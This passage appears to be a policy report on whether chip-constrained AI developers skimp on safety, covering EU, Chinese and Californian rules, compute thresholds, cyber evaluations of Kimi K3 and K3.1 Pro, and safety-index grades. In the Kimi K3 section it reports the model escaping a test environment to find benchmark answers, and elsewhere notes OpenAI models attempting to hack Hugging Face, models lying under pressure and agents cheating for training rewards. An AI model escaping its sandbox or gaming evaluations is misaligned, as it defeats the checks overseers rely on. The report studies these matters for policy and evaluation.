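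Musk's history counts against the claim that founders' aims decide how a company behaves. He helped found OpenAI because he feared AI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anyone predicting xAI's conduct from his stated views would have expected a careful company. But inferring founders' aims from what their companies do would make the claim circular. Commitments that a founder makes in advance and that others can check are probably a better guide to a company's conduct than the founder's statements about AI's dangers.

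### Which duties bind whom

Law is easier to observe than aims. These are the main rules and promises:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for on severe risks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Services for the public in mainland China | Very little | In force since August 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Commitments | 17 companies that signed, including DeepSeek and Z.ai | Red-teaming and safety staff | Voluntary, December 2024 |
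| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No one in particular | Attention to weapons misuse and loss of control | Guidance, September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | A detailed way to meet the Act's duties | Voluntary, July 2025 |
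| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | A published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |

China's binding rules mostly concern content. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model and register it with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

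Chinese developers do this work however short of chips they are, because they can't launch without it. Anthropic even accused DeepSeek of using Claude to produce inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. This is good evidence that a legal duty protects safety work from cuts, but it protects only the work the law requires. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model can't help someone attack a power grid. The rules also don't apply to weights that a developer posts for users abroad.

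In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also address severe harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these harms. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold are subject to the same testing and reporting requirements as closed models. Open-weight models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork as well as the severe-harm duties.

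The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a small company, the fixed sum sets the maximum. That sum was a little over a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and about a sixth of Z.ai's.

The EU has only just begun enforcing its AI Act. Its AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including how much compute they used.

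Mistral's case suggests that law can influence a compute-constrained developer even when its leaders want the law delayed. In July 2025, its chief executive and other European executives asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act, but Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's first list of signatories, that August, included no Chinese developer.

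### A threshold that efficient models can slip under

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives these totals for the main training runs:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
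| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion at most | 33 trillion (assumed) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 206% |

Before post-training, V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to add the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including data they discard. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes V4-Pro about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. About 760 billion such tokens, 2.3% as many as in the main run, would therefore bring the model to the threshold. That is a plausible amount for a model that trains on long agent tasks.

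But the guidelines leave out the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation. On a literal reading, only the training of V4's merged model counts, not the reinforcement learning of its specialists. Developers also have a 30% margin of error. DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

The same exclusion favors anyone who distills a rival's model. Suppose MiniMax collected 65 billion tokens from Claude, and Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each one. Generating those tokens would add 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to MiniMax's total, or 0.13% of the threshold. The far larger amount of compute that made Claude good at coding would not count toward MiniMax's total.

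As training becomes more efficient, compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the new base model has about as much world knowledge as V4-Pro's base model and matches or beats it on several reasoning and coding tests. If both trained on the same number of tokens, the new model used at most a third of the compute. It would have needed over 100 trillion tokens in its main training run to cross the compute threshold.

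The threshold at least doesn't discourage testing. Compute for evaluations and red-teaming doesn't count toward it, so a developer just under the threshold can run more tests without crossing it.

### Designation, and why it may come late

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the threshold should change over time, and that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities can take less compute. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although dozens of models were about to pass the existing threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would leave fewer models above it, but would also drop Kimi K3 below it.

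Designation has two weaknesses when applied to developers behind the frontier. First, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines treat this as a standard that rises as those models improve. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind the frontier, so its developer could argue that it isn't among the most advanced, even if it can do things that alarmed people when a leading model first did them. Second, the number of users also counts toward designation, and the Commission could cite it instead, but users are hard to count when nobody registers to run downloaded weights.

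The other weakness is that a designated model takes on the extra duties only when the Commission informs its developer, which may be after the weights are public. The developer can then still test the model but can't withdraw it. By contrast, a developer that crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, often before training ends.

The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so V4-Pro's main run reaches about 10% of it and K3's about 20%. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that SB 53 counts retraining towards the total, but K3 would need retraining that used about four times the compute of its main run to reach the threshold. The heaviest duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, well above the latest figures for MiniMax, Z.ai or Moonshot. SB 53 therefore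 binds OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but probably none of the Chinese start-ups.

Law and compute overlap as explanations. A shortage of chips pushes developers towards efficient models, and developers of such models have fewer legal duties in Europe and California.

### What customers ask for

Most contracts are private, so the evidence on buyers is indirect. It suggests that buyers care about safety, but mainly the kinds that protect them.

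American companies often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An AI developer can pass without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. In early 2025, Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, citing privacy and data security. Wu and colleagues found that Z.ai's job postings target Chinese state bodies and large foreign companies. Such buyers have good reason to want content control and data that stays on their own machines.

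Government buyers don't seem much stricter about severe risks. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok's posts about Hitler, the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had the same ceiling of $200 million, despite the companies' very different safety records. The same month, a presidential order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which is another requirement about what models say.

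Customers have little commercial reason to pay for safeguards against severe misuse, because the victims would mostly be other people. But they want protection against agents that exceed their instructions or obey hostile commands hidden in a web page. Developing that protection overlaps with research on keeping AI under control, so customers may fund some of that research without meaning to.

A large buyer could ask for more. A government, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer hasn't published tests for weapons and cyberattack risks. The computing for these tests costs a few thousand dollars per model, so even Z.ai could comply.

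## Whether a narrower specialty means fewer dangers

A developer that leaves out images, voice or robotics to save chips has fewer abilities to test, so it can skip the safety work for some dangers. DeepSeek's V4 could only read and write text, so it couldn't make a fake video of a politician, which MiniMax has to guard against with its video generator. A company without a companion app doesn't need to study how lonely teenagers become attached to one.

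The argument is weak for coding, which almost every constrained developer chose. Fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it, understanding the surrounding program and running code to test ideas. An agent that can work on a large program for hours, read the error messages and try again already has most of the skills for both. Specializing in coding may therefore remove many of the milder dangers but keep one of the most severe.

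Moonshot is the best case for checking this, because it released two versions of the same coding-focused model three months apart, and outsiders ran security tests on both.

### How well Kimi K3 can hack

AISI and CAISI tested K3 together soon after Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026. They published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. AISI had planned to test K3 after that release, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited this earlier assessment to a few tests.

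One was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It gives a model credit for each stage it completes in turning a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The other was AISI's simulated corporate network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

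The table also includes the strongest models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's score of zero, both from *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
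| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 | not given | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3 was well behind the leaders and somewhat ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking. But its one complete takeover matters more than its rank in deciding whether it needs safety work. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Because it made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. Real networks are also harder than the test network, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its builders had deliberately left open.

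The scores overstate what an ordinary attacker could get from the US models. The institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary attacker might therefore find K3 more useful than a US model that ranks far above it.

Tests by Irregular, a private company, gave similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3, which Irregular ran on its own machines, did well on short, self-contained security tasks. K3 was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested that solved any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. On open-ended research into real software, it made progress but finished nothing. According to an evaluation described by Lawfare, its predecessor K2.5, released in January,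 was already competitive with closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

Hacking skill can also cause trouble without a hostile user. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that in August K3 escaped a test environment and went online to find the benchmark's answers.

### Did filtered answers leave K3 weak at hacking?

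K3 came close to the best American models on Moonshot's coding comparisons but scored less than half as high as they did on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the gap, if Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers as the White House alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so answers collected from Claude in bulk contain plenty of good programming and very little hacking. A model trained on them would be good at programming but weak at hacking. The institutes could measure the US models' hacking skill only because they had the safeguards turned off, which a company using ordinary accounts could not do.

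If this were true, a leader's filters would limit its imitators as well as its customers, and the imitators would gain some safety without doing the work themselves.

But a time lag would explain the gap more simply. AISI had already found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, and the closed models were improving quickly. Irregular's history of its multi-stage scenarios fits that lag. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero on them. Closed models solved their first ones in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. A developer could therefore show the same gap without ever having distilled anything.

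K3's test results don't match what we would expect if blocked answers were the cause, which is weakness at hacking in general and strength at hard programming that no classifier blocks. Irregular found that K3 lacked the reliability to keep a long operation on track more than it lacked basic security knowledge. K3 also did poorly on some long tasks unrelated to hacking. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work.

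DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a similar profile in CAISI's tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by almost as much in rewriting programs, a task no safety filter would block, as in cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 mini did no better than V4-Pro on the cyber tasks, although OpenAI has no need to collect a rival's filtered answers.

The hypothesis could still be partly right. Anyone can learn basic security from the web, so a filtered teacher might withhold only long and difficult attacks, which is where K3 fell short. Three kinds of evidence would help to settle it:

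- **Scores on long programming tasks that nobody has published.** If K3 trailed the leaders of July 2026 as badly on those as on ExploitBench, its weakness at hacking would need no special explanation. If it kept up with them, the distillation hypothesis would look much better.
- **A controlled experiment.** Researchers could train two copies of a small model, one on a strong model's answers with the filters on and one on the same model's answers with the filters off. The hypothesis predicts that the copy with the filtered teacher would program equally well but hack much worse.
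- **Moonshot's training records.** Even a successful experiment would only show that the mechanism works. Someone would still have to show that K3 learned mainly from Claude.

The ordinary lag is the better explanation on present evidence. Any accidental protection had little practical value because it lasted about three months.

### How Kimi K3.1 Pro learned to hack

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The gains since July therefore came from further training of K3 rather than from a new model built from scratch.

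The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws grew with post-training. The launch announcement, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), attributes this to security-related text in the general mid-training data and a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Mid-training is a stage between the first large training run and post-training. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little too favorable to Moonshot, since somebody there put the security tasks in the mix. Still, hacking seems to have been a by-product of making a better coding agent rather than a goal.

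Independent scores support this. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran both models, and Franzen lists the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
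| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

The big gains are all in tasks where an agent has to carry out many steps, and scores on the security tests rose too. The physics score hardly changed. Someone who saw only the command-line score could have guessed that the model had become better at hacking.

Artificial Analysis (2026) designed the Cyber Index to measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities for defenders. But attackers need to find vulnerabilities as much as defenders do, so a high score is a selling point and also a sign that the agent could help attackers.

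### What removing the security data achieved

Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data from the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding data. It then measured the effect with an in-house test. According to Maier, the test covers recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

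A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin adds that K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7%.

Few developers publish a comparison like this, and Moonshot deserves credit for it. Unless the unfiltered version was an early stage of the same run, Moonshot trained a very large model twice to make the released one less capable in an area where customers pay for capability. It would not have done that if scarcity had forced it to drop safety work.

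The result itself is weak, and probably weaker than it looks. All four scores are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

A test with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages, but getting all four scores that way would be quite a coincidence. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the data was removed. That is poor evidence that the removal had any effect, because if the two results are independent, chance would produce a drop at least that large about a third of the time. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be luck, so it is good evidence that K3.1 Pro hacks far better than K3.

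Because Moonshot's test is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether the tasks were typical, or whether the two versions differed in anything besides the security data. The 81% also doesn't carry over to other tests. K3 never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, yet it did so on a third of Moonshot's tasks. Moonshot's test must be considerably easier, perhaps because of the hints, the choice of software or the three attempts. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would show much better how close it is to the models that scored 76% in July.

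The removal may have done so little because most of the hacking skill came from other training. If hacking mainly takes patience, careful reading of code and the ability to recover from errors, a developer can delete every document about security and still produce a capable attacker by training a model to fix bugs. To remove the rest of the skill, Moonshot would probably have had to weaken the coding ability it sells.

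### The reason Moonshot gave for releasing it

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as by checking software that nobody has reviewed in years, and that this kind of capability should spread gradually.

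This is a real principle, and many developers don't offer one, but it would rarely prevent a release. Given the usual lag in cyber skills, a developer that only has to stay three months behind could publish almost everything it makes. Because the principle only compares a model with others, the permitted level of skill rises whenever the leaders improve, and there is no limit on how much damage a model can do.

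The comparison with closed models is also questionable, because OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A closed model that hacks slightly better than K3.1 Pro may therefore be much less useful to a criminal. Moonshot could answer that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available and did about as well on its test, so K3.1 Pro added little. That is a stronger argument for this release, but every developer can make it by pointing to the model released before its own.

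The law may have partly influenced Moonshot's decision. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot removed the data during training, so it must have started before the proposal, but it may have known that rules were coming. If the final rules cover open weights, Chinese developers will have a legal reason to remove such data, as Moonshot did voluntarily.

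### Whether someone could put the skill back

O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments provide the best evidence that data filtering has lasting effects, but there are several reasons to expect those effects to be less durable in K3.1 Pro.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning, so their models were never trained on the material. Moonshot removed security data only from later stages of training. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already take over a simulated network, so it presumably retains the knowledge from K3's original training.

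Hacking also depends less on knowing facts. An agent can look up a particular flaw it has not retained, because researchers publish most flaws so that people can fix them. Even in the biology experiments, filtered models could use dangerous information once someone provided it.

A government or a large company could also give K3.1 Pro more reinforcement learning on security tasks, but this would take more chips than most criminals can get. Restoring only what Moonshot took out would add little, since that was worth about two tasks out of 21. An attacker who wanted more from the model could let it work for longer, which AISI found lets models complete much harder cyber tasks.

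### What open weights change

Once Moonshot AI had posted the model's weights on its Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, it could no longer take the model back. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter the same day, but if the weights are open, it can only post a safer version and hope that people switch. It also can't see what users do with their copies, so it may never learn of an attack. Few people can run a model this large at home, but many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and each decides what to monitor.

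Open weights also help defenders. In July, models from OpenAI tried to hack into Hugging Face. According to the security company LRQA, Hugging Face's security team couldn't use public hosted models in its defense, so it turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so no internal data left the network, and it had almost no restrictions on security work. LRQA points out that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in promoting language models, but the lack of safeguards that worried AISI and CAISI in K3 still helped the defenders in this case.

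Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally, however. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. At least in the short term, that makes a general increase in hacking skill more of a danger than a benefit.

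### Whether attackers already use cheap open models

Attackers are using cheap open models, according to the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency. On September 22, 2026, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which companies were fixing flaws. Two months later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers were combining automated hacking software, which its makers had meant for testing a company's own defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorized access to hosted models). In the US, the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using one of these tools.

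The warning doesn't show how much of the increase came from open models. If open models had not existed, some attackers would have used the resellers instead. The warning also can't show how many attackers used Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek models. K3.1 Pro can't explain a rise that began in September, because Moonshot didn't release its weights until November.

The attacks were unsophisticated and exploited only known weaknesses. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The software worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. It was also easy to detect, though future versions may not be.

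This makes K3's score of zero out of 41 on ExploitBench less reassuring, because an attacker trying forgotten passwords on ten thousand companies doesn't need a new way into Chrome. K3's average of 17 steps through a weakly defended network is more relevant to what the NCSC describes, and so is a low price. AISI's attempts on that network cost far less with DeepSeek V4-Pro than with Claude Opus 4.6. For this kind of crime, the efficiency that constrained developers specialize in may be more useful than the skill they lack.

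### A specialty in medicine

Baichuan, the Beijing start-up that narrowed its work to medicine, faces different dangers. A medical model can miss the signs of a stroke, recommend the wrong dose or reveal a patient's records. These mistakes hurt the people who use the product, so hospitals have a strong reason to ask about them before buying. By contrast, the victims of a hacking model are usually strangers to both the developer and its customers.

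Some medical knowledge could also contribute to severe harm, because treating infectious disease and making a biological weapon both require an understanding of how pathogens work. A medical AI developer would find data filtering harder to accept than Moonshot would. A coding company can remove every paper on dangerous viruses from its training data and lose very little that its customers want. A medical company can remove computer security data just as easily, but it can't remove much virology without making its product worse. Either company can filter out dangerous knowledge from outside its specialty with little loss to its product, but the dangers closest to what it sells remain.

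A medical product may have abilities outside medicine. Baichuan built its medical model on one of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models, so it probably kept at least some of Qwen's programming ability. If Baichuan tested only the model's medical advice, it would miss whatever else the model could do.

Specializing can still reduce the amount of safety work. A company that sells only coding agents can filter dangerous biology out of its training data, check that the filtering worked, and spend most of its remaining effort on hacking and on agents that exceed their instructions. Hacking tests are relatively cheap because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. A medical AI company's tests cost more because it needs trials with human subjects to find out whether its model would help a novice make a weapon.

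## What constrained developers test and publish

Moonshot measured how well its model could hack with and without security data in its later training, and published both results. The broadest comparison for checking whether other constrained developers publish anything similar is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The index's summer edition covers nine companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax.

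### The grades

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for biological weapons risks. The evidence came from public documents and a survey they sent to each company. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with an A worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. A company's area score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six area scores.

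| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
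| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and who checks those tests. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. "Governance" includes whistleblower protection.

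Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta, and both failed risk assessment. DeepSeek failed four areas and Mistral five.

### What the companies have published

The institute's staff looked for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation. They found none in the documents for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai indicated that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it put through final safety tests, but didn't describe the tests.

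Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a capability result, while Anthropic used CyberGym to judge how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 was. Z.ai had therefore already run a relevant test and could have used the result in a safety assessment with almost no extra resources.

None of the four has published a safety framework, although Z.ai and Mistral promised to when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that compliance is patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments by 2025. DeepSeek signed China's own commitments in December 2024 but not the second round in 2025, which put slightly more emphasis on severe risks.

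The institute also found no public bug bounty at any of the four. Bug bounties pay outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on every kind of question, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their full whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and Meta have published parts of theirs. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have no known reporting channel for employees. Reviewers also cited retaliation at Alibaba against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

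xAI has published more than the four, though not much more. It tested Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception, and it has a framework. But it didn't test whether Grok could automate AI research, and reviewers found no procedure that ties a bad test result to a decision about release. Its bug bounty covers ordinary security flaws and excludes the model's behavior.

Meta did far more testing. It concluded that without safeguards, its Muse Spark model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Several outside companies tested the model before Meta's staff began using it widely, whereas OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after OpenAI's staff had begun using that model widely.

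None of the nine companies ran a trial with human subjects to measure how much the model the institute assessed helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic ran such trials on an earlier Claude model, and an outside laboratory included an earlier Gemini model in one. None of the nine had independent experts check its safety tests either.

### Whether the grades track compute

Safety grades follow compute to some extent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The safety ranking is the same except that Anthropic is first instead of third. With only five companies, a match at least this close would occur by chance about one time in nine.

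Companies with similar compute can also get very different scores. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 1 million, but Anthropic scored twice as high. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 in half a year, according to the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta had plenty of chips throughout, so something else must explain the improvement.

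Z.ai outscored xAI with far less compute. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending an annualized $385 million on compute, enough to rent about 22,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. That is less than 4% of what xAI had at the end of that year. However, the area grades weaken this as evidence against the scarcity argument. Z.ai has a higher grade than xAI only on current harms, where xAI failed after Grok generated sexualized images on a massive scale, including images of children. xAI has the higher grade in risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two areas closest to severe risks.

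Nine companies are too few to isolate the effect of compute, because several other differences line up with it:

- **Country.** The five companies with frameworks are all American and the four without are not. California's disclosure law probably doesn't apply to DeepSeek or Z.ai.
- **Age.** The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023. The other six are older.
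- **Revenue.** Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, a tiny amount next to what the top four companies or their parents earned. Alibaba is the exception, a very large company with a D-.
- **Openness.** DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models, and the other six keep theirs closed.

The sample has no American company that is short of chips, and no company outside the US that clearly has plenty. It therefore can't show whether DeepSeek would publish a framework if it had more chips, or if it were based in the US.

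The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than double the earlier number. The companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include the American coding start-up Magic, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, all much smaller than the leading developers. The list doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese company. A company evidently doesn't need a huge stock of chips to publish a safety framework, although the framework may still be poor.

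### Work that is missing, unpublished or weak

A low grade can mean that a company did no safety work, kept the work private, or published something unconvincing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its survey helps a little, because companies could use it to describe unpublished work.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering also raises the score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers more to credit. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which didn't answer, so the pattern is weaker than the ranking suggests.

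Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Nobody has mentioned any outside testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, so we don't know whether they commissioned any.

The survey also turned up work that Z.ai had probably done but not published. One set of answers describes a formal emergency plan, a 24-hour duty roster, a live drill within the past year and the ability to restore an older model worldwide within 12 hours. The appendix prints these answers under Alibaba, but they are probably Z.ai's, because Alibaba didn't return the survey and reviewers credited Z.ai with this kind of preparation. The GLM-5 report doesn't mention any of these measures.

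DeepSeek has published safety work late. It released R1 in January 2025 with hardly any safety results. The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September had a long safety section, which DeepSeek had expanded during peer review. DeepSeek ran public benchmarks and its own tests, including tests in dozens of languages and jailbreak attempts. It rated the model's safety as moderate without a filter, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and much better with the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service. The tests mainly checked whether R1 gave harmful answers and didn't measure how much it could help someone build a weapon.

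The *Nature* paper shows that DeepSeek could do a reasonable amount of safety testing and would publish it when a journal's referees asked. The institute found nothing comparable for V4 seven months later. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 to 0.47 between the two editions, though the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer.

The index is already out of date in places. In September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October, it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating to earn rewards in training.

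### What independent tests found

Independent tests show how a model behaves even when its developer publishes nothing. The index includes several sets of results from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, but none for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Model | Refused requests that break laws or company policies | Answered hazardous virology questions | Attacks on agents that worked | Lied under pressure |
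|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 42.3% | 44.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 84.0% | 41.5% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 99.5% | 68.0% | 53.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77% | 43.9% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 78% | 100% | 90.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 94% | 98.4% | 75.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 86% | 99.5% | no result | 38.5% |
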